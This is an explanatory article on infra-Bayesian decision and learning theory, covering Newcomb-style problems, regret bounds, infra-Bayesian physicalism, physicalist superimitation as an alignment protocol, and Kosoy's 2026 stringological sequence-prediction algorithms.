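This is a version of the Ellsberg paradox. Many people prefer red to black, and also prefer black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow. No single value of q justifies both preferences, since the first requires q below 1/3 and the second requires q above 1/3. The maximin rule gives both preferences. In her thesis, Kosoy uses a two-urn version, in which people usually value a bet on an urn of unknown composition less than the same bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls.

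The urn also shows why an infra-Bayesian agent may want to randomize. Bets on black and yellow are each worth $0 in the worst case. If the agent tosses a fair coin to choose between them, its chance of winning is ½q + ½(2/3 − q) = 1/3, whatever q is, so the coin toss guarantees an expected $33.33. A Bayesian never gains from randomizing, because one of the options is always at least as good as the mixture.

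Valuing a bet on black at nothing may seem too pessimistic. An agent that knew there were at least 20 balls of each colour could use a narrower set and would value the bet at $22.22. But someone has to choose the set, and people can dispute that choice just as they dispute a Bayesian's prior.

The same caution protects Ingrid, Gelb's infra-Bayesian counterpart to Bob. Her credal set contains every way Omega's choice of question might be related to the true answers. Whatever answers she plans to give, the set includes a case in which Omega asks a question she will get wrong whenever such a question exists. Betting therefore has a negative worst-case value, so she declines. She would also decline if Omega chose questions at random, even though betting would then earn her five cents a round.

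### Consistent updating

Credal sets are not enough once an agent has to learn from observations and act on them. The first post on the theory, by Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* (the forum names of Appel and Kosoy), explains why with a small game. A fair coin lands, the agent sees it, and the agent says "heads" or "tails". The agent doesn't know which of two environments it is in and has no probabilities for them:

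- In COPY, it receives 1 for naming the side that came up and 0 otherwise.
- In REVERSE HEADS, it always receives 0.5 if the coin lands tails. If the coin lands heads, it receives 1 for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

When the coin lands tails, the agent should say "tails", since this helps in COPY and does no harm in REVERSE HEADS. The remaining question is what it should say when the coin lands heads.

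| Plan for heads | Expected reward in COPY | Expected reward in REVERSE HEADS | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say "heads" | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Say "tails" | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

Before the toss, the agent should plan to say "tails" either way. If the coin lands heads and the agent applies Bayes' rule to each environment separately, it keeps both unchanged, because both gave heads a probability of 1/2. Saying "heads" now gives 1 in one environment and 0 in the other, and saying "tails" gives the reverse, so the worst case is 0 for either answer. The agent no longer has a reason to follow its plan, although it has learned nothing that counts against the plan.

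The agent has lost the record of the reward it would have had if the coin had landed tails. The tails branch contributed 0.5 to the expected reward in COPY and 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS. If the agent keeps these amounts, saying "heads" is worth 0.5 + 0.5 = 1 in COPY and 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 in REVERSE HEADS, as in the table. The agent then follows its plan.

Appel and Kosoy therefore replace each probability distribution with a pair (λμ, b), in which μ is a distribution, λ is a scale factor and b is an offset. The pair values a reward function f at

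λ E_μ[f] + b.

When the agent observes an event, it keeps the part of λμ that agrees with the event and adds the expected reward from the rest to b. An infradistribution is a suitable set of pairs (λμ, b), and its value for f is the lowest that any pair gives. After each update, the agent shifts and rescales the whole set so that constant rewards of 0 and 1 are again worth 0 and 1. In the coin game, it subtracts 0.25 from every value and divides by 0.5. The worst-case values become 0 for "heads" and 0.5 for "tails", so the two bets keep their order. When the set contains only one pair, the procedure reduces to Bayes' rule.

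The drawback of this consistency is that an agent's updates depend on its goals, unlike a Bayesian's. The offset depends on the rewards in branches that did not happen, so two agents with the same hypotheses and evidence can update differently if they want different things.

### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, an agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box. It may take the opaque box alone or both. Before the agent chooses, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it expects the agent to take only that box, and otherwise leaves it empty.

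*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes these as problems where the world contains several pieces that are approximately the agent. Standard Bayesian theory is hard to apply even to the agent's view of itself, because it gives every logical truth a probability of 1. An agent that knows its own source code should then already know what it will do.

Suppose an infra-Bayesian agent treats the two possible predictions as two environments and assigns them no probabilities.

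| Agent's choice | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The ordinary maximin rule gives the wrong answer in Newcomb's problem. Taking one box could leave the agent with nothing, while taking both guarantees $1,000, so the agent takes both. But the predictor is never wrong, so the $0 and $1,001,000 outcomes never occur.

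Appel and Kosoy's solution, the "Nirvana trick", is to have the agent treat any outcome in which the prediction was wrong as infinitely good. Murphy, their name for whatever picks the worst case, never picks such an outcome, so wrong predictions no longer affect the worst case. The worst case for taking one box is now the smaller of $1,000,000 and infinity, which is $1,000,000. For taking both boxes, it is the smaller of infinity and $1,000, which is $1,000. The agent therefore takes one box and receives $1,000,000.

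With infinite rewards, the trick works only for agents that don't randomize. An agent that tossed a coin to choose between one box and two would prove either prediction wrong half the time, and even a 50% chance of an infinite reward would make the coin toss look infinitely good. Appel and Kosoy also considered a finite version, in which the agent receives the maximum reward forever after a wrong prediction, but that version covers fewer problems.

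*Formalizing Newcombian problems with fuzzy infra-Bayesianism* gives a newer version of the trick without the infinite reward. It uses losses between 0 and 1, so the worst case is the highest expected loss, and it allows probabilities to add up to less than 1. A wrong prediction is a logical contradiction and has no probability, so it adds nothing to the expected loss, and the worst case is again one in which the prediction is correct. According to a later comment on the 2020 post, the trick began as a "weird hack that happens to work" and now follows from the most elegant form of the mathematics.

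Evidential decision theory also recommends taking one box, because it favours the action that would be the best news. Causal decision theory recommends taking both, because it considers only what the action causes. The infra-Bayesian answer differs from the evidential one in a problem called XOR blackmail. A house has a 1% chance of termites, which would do $1 million of damage. A blackmailer knows whether the house has termites and can predict whether the owner will pay him. He sends a letter asking for $1,000 in two cases: the house is clear and the owner will pay, or the house has termites and the owner won't pay.

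An owner who pays on receiving the letter has an expected cost of 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990, compared with $10,000 for an owner who never pays. An owner following evidential decision theory pays, because paying is evidence that the house is clear. The infra-Bayesian agent refuses, as does an agent following causal decision theory.

In counterfactual mugging, a predictor tosses a coin and asks an agent for $100 if it lands heads. If it lands tails, the predictor gives the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have paid on heads. A policy of paying is worth 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950 on average. Agents that follow the older evidential and causal decision theories refuse once they see heads, but an infra-Bayesian agent pays.

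An agent could get the same results by choosing its whole policy in advance and never updating, as in updateless decision theory. Appel and Kosoy's contribution is to get this behaviour from an agent that does update.

The method fails when the agent never gets a chance to prove the predictor wrong. Suppose both boxes are transparent, and the predictor fills the second one only if it expects the agent to take that box alone on seeing it full. If the predictor wrongly expects the agent to take both, it leaves the second box empty, and the agent can't show what it would have done with a full one. No infinite reward results, so the agent must still include this possibility in its worst case and can't count on more than $1,000. The theorem in Gelb's series therefore requires a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, an agent's results must not depend on what it would do in situations it never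 reaches.

### Learning which constraint is true

So far the agent has known its credal set. Learning theory is about how well it can do when it must learn which of many sets is correct. Kosoy's thesis studies this for multi-armed bandits, in which a learner repeatedly chooses one of several options, called arms, and observes an outcome. Each arm has an unknown credal set. In every round, nature may choose any distribution from that set, and its choice can depend on everything that has happened so far.

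Let V be the highest worst-case reward per round that an agent could secure if it knew the sets. The regret over N rounds is

N × V − the lowest expected total reward that nature can force on the learner.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) calls a problem learnable if some algorithm keeps total regret over N rounds within a constant times N^p, for some p below 1. Regret per round then shrinks towards zero as N grows.

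This target is lower than the usual one, which is the reward from the best arm in hindsight. Appel and Kosoy chose it because in some robust problems, regret against the best choice in hindsight must grow exponentially with episode length. The target also leads to less pessimism than the maximin rule suggests, because several hypotheses can be true at once. If an arm always gives a reward of at least 0.7, the hypothesis that it always gives at least 0.2 is also true. An algorithm with low regret against every hypothesis will receive, on average, at least about as much reward as the most favourable true hypothesis guarantees.

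One example in the thesis is a town with three roads and two sets of traffic lights. Residents make a steady total number of leisure trips, but they switch unpredictably between the beach and the cinema, perhaps partly because of the lights. The learner has to discover the total and choose light timings that keep waiting times low however the trips divide. Standard stochastic bandit theory needs a fixed distribution for each timing, which the switching rules out. Adversarial bandit theory can handle infinitely many timings only if waiting times vary with them in a regular way, and they may not, because drivers may change their habits abruptly.

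Kosoy's algorithm keeps a list of the hypotheses that still fit the data. It takes the one that promises the highest worst-case reward and plays that hypothesis's best arm until the outcomes narrow the list substantially, and then it repeats the process. If the promise was accurate, the learner did well. If not, it has learned something. Apart from logarithmic factors and a term that doesn't grow with N, its regret is at most proportional to

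(R/S) × D² × W^(5/6) × √N.

D is the dimension of the space that describes the hypotheses, and W is the number of linear conditions that each credal set imposes. R measures how unevenly the hypotheses are scaled. S is the sine of a generalized angle between the credal sets and the boundary of the space of outcomes, and learning is hard when that angle is small. If the hypotheses also lead to sufficiently different outcomes, regret grows only with the logarithm of N.

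This bound is larger than necessary. For ordinary linear bandits, which are a special case, the thesis gives regret of order D²√N, but earlier researchers had shown that D√N is attainable, which is ten times smaller when D = 10.

The conditions on the sets are a more serious restriction. The theorem requires each hypothesis to fix certain averages exactly, as the leisure example fixes the expected total of trips, but "at least this much" is also a natural form for a partial hypothesis. Kosoy shows that hypotheses in the form of inequalities can be far harder to learn. In one family, regret must grow at least as fast as N to the power (D − 3)/(D − 1). For D = 21 the exponent is 0.9, so regret per round would hardly fall.

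Appel and Kosoy's paper closes the gap for linear bandits by reducing D² to D. Their more general method has two parts, one for predicting outcomes and one for choosing actions. The predictor works like a betting market. Each hypothesis has a bettor who profits if the hypothesis is true and the market's odds contradict it. One extra bettor profits whenever the odds overestimate the reward. The algorithm sets the odds so that the bettors' total wealth stays the same whatever happens. No bettor can then keep winning for long, so the odds can't stay badly wrong or keep overestimating the reward. The second part chooses actions that either yield high reward or help distinguish the remaining hypotheses.

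They also apply the method to episodic reinforcement learning, where each action can change the agent's next state. For T episodes of length H, with S now the number of states and A the number of actions, their regret bound is of order H√(S³AT). The best earlier bound was H²(SAT²)^(1/3), although one of its factors of H comes only from measuring rewards on a larger scale. The new bound grows more slowly with the number of episodes but faster with the number of states. With rewards on the same scale, and ignoring constants and logarithms, the new bound is smaller only when T exceeds S⁷A, which is 40 million episodes for ten states and four actions.

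Neither work provides an efficient algorithm. The thesis does not consider how much computation is needed, and Appel and Kosoy say that their algorithm is not computationally efficient. They leave open whether any polynomial-time algorithm can match its dependence on T. The guarantee is no use to an agent that can't run the algorithm, and limited computing power was one of the reasons for giving up realizability. Kosoy turned to this problem in her later work on sequence prediction and on tractable bandits.

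### Predicting several answers at once

Kosoy (2025), in *Ambiguous Online Learning*, removes both probabilities and actions, leaving only prediction. A hypothesis h assigns each situation x a set of possible labels. The learner predicts a set α and then sees one label y. Its prediction is correct if

y ∈ α ⊆ h*(x),

where h* is the true hypothesis. The prediction must include what happened, and must not include anything the true hypothesis rules out. In a file of Python code that begins "2=", for example, the next character has to be "=". After "2==" it could be "3" or "x" but not "#". A learner that always predicted every character would never be surprised, but it would still be making mistakes.

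Kosoy proves that the worst-case number of mistakes over N rounds either stays below a constant, grows roughly as √N, or grows in proportion to N, depending on the class of hypotheses. In classical online learning, the √N case cannot occur.

The middle case arises because the learner can't detect some of its mistakes. If its prediction includes an impossible label, that label never appears, but a possible label might never appear either, so the learner can't tell the two apart. Suppose there are 1,000 positions, each labelled 0 or 1 whenever it comes up. At one secret position the label is always 1, and elsewhere it can be either. Predicting only 1 is risky at ordinary positions, but predicting "0 or 1" at the secret position is a mistake the learner can't detect. A learner can be forced to make 999 mistakes within a million rounds. With 1,000 classical hypotheses, it can always avoid making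 more than nine.

Learning theorists had already found the same three possibilities in apple tasting, a problem in which the learner finds out whether an apple is good only by biting into it. Kosoy shows how to translate apple-tasting problems into ambiguous learning without changing the number of mistakes the learner makes.

These bounds assume that one of the multivalued hypotheses is true. Kosoy does not treat the case in which all of them are false.

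### Robust control and imprecise probability

Much of this has a long history. Peter Walley and Isaac Levi developed theories of imprecise probability decades ago, including ones that represent beliefs as sets of distributions. Kosoy points out in her thesis that choosing by the worst case in a credal set has the same mathematical structure as a two-player zero-sum game. Engineers and computer scientists have also studied robust Markov decision processes, in which an agent plans for the worst member of a set of possible models.

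Researchers in robust reinforcement learning usually train an agent in a simulator to cope with any real environment close enough to the simulation. This assumes that they have a good simulator and that the agent can learn its behaviour exactly. Appel and Kosoy's agent instead learns directly from the real environment and has to discover which constraints that environment satisfies. Appel and Kosoy had predecessors in this too, since the earlier bound for episodes came from research on learning to play games against an opponent.

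The new parts of infra-Bayesianism are therefore more specific than its general idea. They include an update rule that uses an offset to account for rewards from unrealized branches, a treatment of predictors that fits this rule, and regret bounds for broad classes of unknown credal sets. The update rule and the treatment of predictors belong to the general theory of infradistributions, while the regret bounds so far use only credal sets.

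### The first simulated agents

In May 2026 Aryal and colleagues reported what they describe as the first working infra-Bayesian reinforcement learning agent. It stores only the corner points of its infradistribution, which are enough to find the worst case. Updating never creates new corners, so the list doesn't grow. As a check, they gave the agent a single distribution and ran it on four ordinary two-armed bandits. It behaved exactly like a Bayesian agent.

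Aryal and colleagues' next bandit had two arms whose chances of paying out could change every round, between 0.3 and 0.7 for the first arm and between 0.4 and 0.8 for the second. The infra-Bayesian agent always chose the second arm, which guaranteed an average payout of at least 0.4. Its regret was at most 0.3 a round, when the first arm's chance was 0.7 and the second's was 0.4. A Bayesian who settled on the first arm could have a regret of 0.5 a round, but this Bayesian started out certain that each arm's chance was at a particular end of its range. The researchers acknowledge that a Bayesian with a uniform prior would also choose the second arm.

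Another experiment used Newcomb's problem with payoffs of $1 and $10 and predictors of varying accuracy. Taking one box is best if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched choices at that threshold. It knew the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy from the start, so the experiment tested its decision rule, not its ability to learn.

The fullest comparison tested an infra-Bayesian agent against two Bayesian agents on a bandit with a possible trap. One arm gave a reward 70% of the time and the other 30%. In risky worlds, the 70% arm also carried a small chance of losing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent did not assign a probability to being in a risky world. One Bayesian agent was greedy, always taking the arm that looked best. The other used Thompson sampling, which explores by acting on hypotheses drawn at random from the agent's beliefs.

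| Share of worlds that are risky | Agent | Its prior for a risky world | Median regret | Runs with a catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 99% | 9.6 | 4% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 99% | 28.8 | 7.5% |
| 99% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 609.6 | 65% |
| 99% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 595.2 | 64.5% |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | none | 39.6 | 0% |
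| 1% | Greedy Bayesian | 1% | 0.4 | 1.5% |
| 1% | Thompson sampling | 1% | 1.6 | 1.5% |

The infra-Bayesian agent did far better than Bayesians whose priors were badly wrong and matched the greedy Bayesian whose prior was right. In mostly safe worlds, however, its median regret was 39.6, about 100 times that of the greedy Bayesian, because it plans for the worst case, which is rare there. Each choice of the worse arm in those worlds adds 0.4 to regret, so 39.6 amounts to choosing it 99 times.

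The paper's title claims that infra-Bayesian agents outperform classical ones in worst-case robustness. The results support this for small problems in which the Bayesian's prior is wrong and the infra-Bayesian's set of possibilities is right. They don't test the problem that motivated the theory, in which the agent has no true hypothesis. Even the badly mistaken Bayesians gave the risky world a probability of 1%, so their hypotheses included the truth but had the wrong weights. The comparison also leaves out other robust methods, which might have avoided the trap just as well.

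All the tasks were stateless, meaning that the agent's choices did not change the situations it faced later. The agent's regret still grew in proportion to time, unlike in Kosoy's theorems. Aryal and colleagues list multi-step decisions, continuous states and large sets of hypotheses as future work.

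## The learning-theoretic agenda: from agent theory to efficient prediction

Infra-Bayesianism is one part of a larger plan. In her funding request for CORAL, Kosoy wrote that a mathematical theory of agents should eventually let researchers analyse the dangers of unaligned AI rigorously, and prove that a method of alignment works under clearly stated assumptions. The theory has to cover agents with limited computing power, which must find patterns efficiently, reason about their own reasoning and deal with other agents as capable as themselves. Another part, infra-Bayesian physicalism, treats the agent as a program running somewhere in the physical world. Kosoy's candidate method of alignment, physicalist superimitation, depends on it.

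### Infra-Bayesian physicalism

Physics describes fields and particles, but an ordinary learning agent predicts only its own observations. To use a physical theory, it needs "bridge rules" that translate particles into the pixels of its camera. Kosoy discussed the trouble this causes in her second podcast interview with Filan, *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022). If someone throws a towel over the camera, the agent might consider the hypothesis that physics works as usual until every pixel goes black, and that a constant of nature then changes. This is absurd as a claim about particles, because the laws of nature would have to depend on one particular camera. But in terms of pixels it is only slightly more complicated than ordinary physics, so an agent that prefers simple hypotheses takes it seriously.

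In *Infra-Bayesian physicalism* (2021), Kosoy and Appel describe the world from the outside and have the agent look for itself in it. Each hypothesis covers both the physical state of the universe and the results of computations. The agent can be uncertain about both, and the two are connected. For example, someone who types 7 × 9 into a working calculator may not know the answer but knows that the screen will show it.

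The agent also has to work out which programs the universe runs. Kosoy and Appel's test for this, the bridge transform, compares how the world would look under two different outputs of a program. If the two worlds have nothing in common, the universe runs the program, and if they partly overlap, the overlap determines the probability that it does.

The agent locates itself in the world by applying this test to its own source code. To check whether a hypothesis predicts that it will see a red room, the agent imagines its program receiving the red room as input and deciding to lift either the left hand or the right. If the world would look different in the two cases under that hypothesis, then the hypothesis implies that the universe runs the agent's program on that input, and so predicts a red room.

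A physicalist agent's goals are also about computations. It can care about a person it never observes, because that person's mind is a computation that the universe runs. But it can't prefer a real chair to a perfect simulation of one, or care whether a computation runs once or many times. Kosoy defended this indifference to copies by asking when one computer becomes two. Two servers in different rooms look like two copies, but it is much less clear whether one machine counts as two if it computes every byte twice to guard against errors, or if it has thicker wires.

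The agent chooses its whole policy in advance, so it doesn't need the infra-Bayesian update rule. (Kosoy acknowledged to Filan that Gilboa and Schmeidler had already published an equivalent rule in a different mathematical form.) The agent must trust its memories to learn anything, but someone might be simulating it with a false past. Kosoy and Appel therefore have the agent take responsibility only for what it does after an unbroken history of its own observations and actions.

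The original article did not prove any bounds on how much such an agent would lose while learning, but Kosoy expected simple bounds to hold. For instance, if a harmless experiment would reveal which universe the agent is in, the agent should do about as well as if it had known from the start.

She has also applied the theory to quantum mechanics, because physicists disagree about what its equations imply about reality. In her sketch, the universe measures every observable quantity at once. The standard quantum rule gives the probabilities for each quantity separately, and her hypothesis doesn't specify the correlations between them. In 2022 she believed this reproduced all the usual predictions, but she had written out the details only for some simple cases.

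### The monotonicity problem

A physicalist agent can become certain that the universe runs a program, but never that it doesn't, because there may always be a finer level of reality, beneath even the quantum fields, that runs more programs. Since the agent plans for the worst case, it assumes that any program it dislikes is already running and will not be stopped. The original theory therefore allows only goals for which an extra running program never makes things worse, a restriction Kosoy and Appel call the monotonicity principle. Human preferences violate it, since most people would rather that no computation amounting to a person in agony took place.

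A toy world with one lamp shows how this happens. The agent can connect the lamp to a program, and the lamp then lights if the program outputs 1 and stays dark if it outputs 0. If the agent doesn't connect the lamp, it stays dark whatever the program would output. Suppose the agent loses 1 if the program runs and 0 if it doesn't.

| | Lamp connected | Lamp disconnected |
|---|---|---|
| Does the program run, by the original test? | Yes | Possibly |
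| Worst-case loss, by the original test | 1 | 1 |
| Does the program run, by the revised test? | Yes | No |
| Worst-case loss, by the revised test | 1 | 0 |

Under the original test, the agent has no reason to leave the lamp disconnected. An agent with the opposite goal, which loses 1 if the program doesn't run, doesn't have this problem and connects the lamp.

About a year after the article appeared, Kosoy called the conflict with human preferences the strongest objection to the theory. Every solution she knew of required accepting something philosophically strange, though physicalism was still her best guess.

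Marcus Ogren's *Non-Monotonic Infra-Bayesian Physicalism* (2025) contains the revised test. Ogren starts from the possibilities that the original test allows and discards those in which more computations run than the hypothesis about physics requires. Under the revised test, the program definitely doesn't run when the lamp is disconnected. Ogren proves that the results always meet two conditions for a coherent hypothesis about computations. One is that an agent can't be certain that 7 × 9 is 63 unless something in the universe has worked it out.

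This removes the restriction on goals. But the agent now assumes that each hypothesis describes the world completely, which it still can't verify. It could conclude that nobody is suffering when a more detailed description would include someone who is. This risk seems acceptable, since people also assume, when they break a rock, that they haven't overlooked anyone suffering in it.

Ogren also argues that the theory probably captures something deep, because it was designed to deal with bridge rules and turned out to help with many other problems, including embedded agency and goals about things nobody observes. This is some evidence for the theory, but several of these solutions follow from the single decision to define goals in terms of computations, so they are not independent successes.

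### Physicalist superimitation

That decision matters for alignment because it gives all physicalist agents goals about the same thing, so it makes sense to say that an AI system and its user have the same goal. A shared goal is hard even to define if each agent's rewards depend on its own observations.

Kosoy's overview, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), presents physicalist superimitation as a hypothesized protocol for reliably learning a user's values and acting on them. The protocol was formerly called PreDCA, short for "precursor detection, classification and assistance". The AI first looks for its precursors, roughly the agents whose choices determined whether it would exist. It then identifies the user among them, infers the user's goal and pursues it.

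Any behaviour is consistent with many goals, so the AI needs a way to rank them. An early version gives a goal U the score

2^(−K(U)) / p(U),

where K(U) is the length in bits of the shortest description of U, and p(U) is the probability that a randomly chosen policy would achieve U at least as well as the user's own. Suppose that "keep the garden alive" takes 20 bits to describe and that only one random policy in 2⁵⁰ would do it as well as the user does. Its score is 2³⁰. The goal "anything at all" takes perhaps one bit, but every policy achieves it equally well, so it scores only 1/2.

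A commenter noticed that an odd goal might get the highest score. Suppose the goal is to act exactly as this particular brain does, and the brain takes B bits to describe. If a random policy chooses uniformly between two actions at each of N steps, it has a 2^(−N) chance of matching the brain throughout, and the goal scores 2^(N−B). If the brain lives long enough, this is higher than the score of any sensible goal. The problem depends on how the AI draws its random policies. If it favours simple ones, so that a policy with a B-bit description has a probability of about 2^(−B), the odd goal scores only about 1.

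Nobody has proved that the protocol works. One of Kosoy's main concerns was that the definition of a precursor might have gaps, and she said that closing them would ultimately take mathematical research.

A critic later worried that Kosoy and Appel might decide on their own that they had solved alignment and build a superintelligence with a newer version of the protocol. Kosoy replied that she did hope to build one, but only after the theory had developed much further and researchers had tested its assumptions. They would need to reduce the assumptions to a simple core, connect them to physics, cognitive science and evolutionary biology, and study scaled-down models with tools based on the theory. Her last condition was that it had become infeasible to wait longer because other projects were about to produce unaligned superintelligence and refused to agree to a pause. CORAL would support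 a global moratorium that included its own work, but without one she would not promise to wait for academic consensus. A small group would therefore make the decision under extreme time pressure, so it matters how much they could establish beforehand.

### Toy models and impossible computers

Kosoy considers the gap between theory and practical algorithms the most serious criticism of her agenda, and of agent foundations generally. By her account, every model in the agenda before 2026 was either far too simple to represent general intelligence or impossible to run. The simple models included bandits and decision problems small enough to list every state in a table. AIXI is the extreme case of a model that can't be run, but even the versions of it with limited computing power need far too much computation.

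This makes it reasonable to ask whether the theory can be ready in time. In a discussion of Abram Demski's ideas for developing safer AI, a commenter doubted that anyone could "complete" a theory of agents, particularly soon. Demski seemed to have in mind the timetable of the *AI 2027* forecast, which would leave about two years. The commenter agreed that alignment needed a more rigorous theory, but expected that any version of infra-Bayesianism that could compete with language models would be a cautious adjustment to their training, and that few of the theorems would still apply. Another participant called this a failure of imagination and suggested designs closer to model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent plans using an explicit model of its environment.

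Kosoy replied that she had meant "complete" in the sense that information theory is complete, because it exists and engineers can use it to design communication systems. Complexity theorists likewise understood what computational difficulty was even though many of their main conjectures remained unproven. She conceded that "create" would have been a better word. She also thought that no method was likely to reduce the danger much within two years, but that the world more likely than not had over 15 years. Whether she can reach her goal in time depends on that estimate. She declined to discuss practical versions of infra-Bayesianism in public because she thought the information could be harmful.

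### Measuring how repetitive a sequence is

In her 2026 papers, Kosoy tries to close the gap by working on prediction. Her idea, which she calls compositional learning theory, is that much of the world consists of parts made of smaller parts, and a learner that exploits this might need far less data and computation. In the simple setting the papers use, a predictor sees a sequence one symbol at a time and guesses each symbol before it appears. Kosoy wants a fast algorithm with a limit on its number of mistakes that depends on how complicated the sequence is.

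One of her measures comes from stringology, the study of algorithms on strings of symbols. A straight-line program is a list of rules, each of which defines a name as a string of symbols and other names, without any circular definitions. It produces exactly one sequence. The rules

X = abra, S = X c a d X

produce "abracadabra". The size of a program is the total length of the right-hand sides, here 4 + 5 = 9, and the straight-line complexity of a sequence is the size of its smallest program. Long sequences can have very small programs. The Fibonacci word begins with 0 and 01, and each later stage joins the previous two, giving 010, 01001, 01001010 and so on. Ten rules of length two produce 144 of its symbols, and each further rule multiplies the length by about 1.6.

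Automaticity measures a different kind of simplicity. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that moves between them as it reads its input. The automaticity of a sequence is the number of states in the smallest automaton that can read any position's base-k digits and give the symbol at that position. In the Thue–Morse sequence, 01101001…, the symbol is 0 if the position, counted from 0, has an even number of 1s in binary, and 1 otherwise. Position 6 is 110 in binary, so its symbol is 0. Two states are enough for this sequence, one for an even number of 1s read so far and one for an odd number.

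### Predicting the Thue–Morse sequence by hand

*Stringological sequence prediction I* introduces Hierarchical Dictionary Plurality (HDP), an algorithm for sequences of low automaticity. In base 2, HDP divides the sequence into blocks of two, four, eight and so on, and stores each distinct block once. To predict the next symbol, it finds the largest block size at which at least one stored block matches the part of the current block seen so far. It then picks the most common next symbol among the matching blocks of that size. If no block matches at any size, 0 and 1 tie. Ties go to 0 in this example.

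| Position | Blocks that vote | Prediction | Actual symbol | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | right |
| 1 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| 2 | 01 | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| 3 | 0 and 1 | 0 | 0 | right |
| 4 | 0110 | 0 | 1 | wrong |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | 0 | right |
| 6 | 01 and 10 | 0 | 0 | right |
| 7 | 01 | 1 | 1 | right |

At position 2, HDP has stored only the pair 01, so it predicts another 01. The 1 that appears rules this out, and at position 3 HDP has no stored pair that begins with 1. By position 4, it has stored 0110 and predicts that this will repeat. The next mistake comes at position 8, where it predicts that the first eight symbols will repeat. After that, it makes one mistake each time the length doubles, for a total of 20 in the first 1,048,576 symbols.

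HDP works because few blocks are possible. Once the automaton has read the leading digits of a position, its state determines the whole block that follows. An automaton with m states therefore allows at most m different blocks of each size. Each mistake also eliminates at least half of the blocks that were voting. Kosoy proves that for a sequence of length n, the number of mistakes is at most of order

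k × m × log(m + 1) × (log n)²,

with logarithms to base 2. For the first million or so symbols of Thue–Morse, this comes to about 2,500 before any constant factor, so the bound can be very loose.

### From blocks to copies

The user of HDP has to choose a base k, and a sequence that is simple in one base can be complicated in another. Straight-line complexity avoids this problem because, for any base k, it is at most of order k log n times the automaticity in that base.

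Kosoy's algorithm for it, Lempel–Ziv Plurality (LZP), uses the LZ77 compression method, which cuts a sequence into pieces. Each piece is either a new symbol or the longest possible copy of something that began earlier. A copy may overlap with its source, so LZ77 cuts "abababab" into a, b and ababab. LZP assumes that the current piece is a copy. It finds every earlier place where the piece so far occurs, and counts one vote for the symbol that came next at each place.

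The proof is short. A piece begins with fewer than n possible sources. Every mistake within it eliminates at least half of them, and the true source always survives, so there can be at most log n mistakes after the first symbol. Allowing for a mistake on the first symbol too, a sequence of m pieces causes at most

m × (1 + log n)

mistakes. The number of pieces never exceeds the straight-line complexity, so the bound also holds with m as the straight-line complexity. For the first 1,048,576 symbols of the Fibonacci word, which needs at most 58 pieces, LZP makes no more than 58 × 21 = 1,218 mistakes, about one in 860.

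A good mistake bound is fairly easy to get if computing time doesn't matter. Kosoy proves that one exists whenever few enough sequences have low complexity, since a predictor can predict by a vote over all simple continuations. But there may be exponentially many continuations. LZP stores only the pieces, which takes memory of order m log n. It searches them without decompressing the sequence, using an index that Kempa and Kociumaka published in 2023. For highly repetitive sequences, LZP's running time is nearly proportional to their length. Kosoy says she knows of no earlier use of LZ77 for prediction. She developed the core mathematics almost entirely herself, then had Gemini and Claude write most of the rest from her notes, including some details of the proofs, which she reviewed.

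Solomonoff induction, the ideal predictor behind AIXI, has a stronger guarantee, but no computer can run it. If a program of K bits generates the sequence, that program has a prior weight of about 2^(−K), so the predictor's total logarithmic loss is at most about K bits. Each mistake on a binary sequence adds at least one bit of loss, because the predictor gave the true symbol a probability of 1/2 or less. It therefore makes at most about K mistakes, however long the sequence is. It can also learn patterns that don't involve repetition, such as the digits of π. A short program can print these digits, but as far as anyone knows they contain no more long repeats than random digits would, so LZP would do no better than guessing.

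In 1992, Feder, Merhav and Gutman published a predictor that computers can run, based on a related compression method, LZ78. They proved that over n symbols it makes at most of order n/√(log n) more mistakes than the best predictor that looks only at a fixed number of recent symbols. For a million symbols, this is about 224,000, ignoring constants. For the most repetitive sequences, such as those of low automaticity, Kosoy's bound is of order (log n)², or about 400. LZ78 always divides n symbols into at least about √n pieces, while LZ77 can use as few as about log n. The 1992 result is stronger for irregular sequences, because it guarantees performance close to that of the best fixed-memory predictor even when many mistakes are unavoidable and Kosoy's bound guarantees little or nothing.

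### Interleaved patterns

Straight-line programs join strings end to end, but many patterns are interleaved, like a weekly event in a daily record. *Stringological sequence prediction II* deals with interleaved patterns, starting from an automaton that reads the digits of a position from last to first. Positions that share their last digits lie at regular intervals, so the algorithm, Tabular Plurality, looks for regularly spaced subsequences that agree with each other.

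The July paper also introduces arithmetic repetition systems, which don't depend on a base. Each equation in such a system either gives the symbol at one position, or states that one regularly spaced subsequence copies another from earlier positions. Write u[i] for the symbol at position i. Five equations describe a Thue–Morse sequence of any length:

- u[0] = 0
- u[1] = 1
- u[2i] = u[i] for i ≥ 1
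- u[4i + 1] = u[2i + 1] for i ≥ 1
- u[4i + 3] = u[i] for i ≥ 0

The sequence's arithmetic repetition complexity is the number of equations in the smallest system. Kosoy gives an algorithm that runs in polynomial time and, when the complexity is m, makes at most on the order of m log n mistakes. But she found no useful limit on how much memory it needs, so it may have to store the whole history.

A zipline program is a straight-line program that interleaves strings instead of joining them. Zipping 0110 with 1001 takes one symbol from each in turn and gives 01101001. Any straight-line program can be written using only rules that join two strings at a time, but no sequence of two-way zips can replace a three-way zip. Kosoy shows that a zipline program yields an arithmetic repetition system of similar size. If the program is "synchronous", meaning that each named string always appears at the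 same spacing in the final sequence, the system is no larger than the program.

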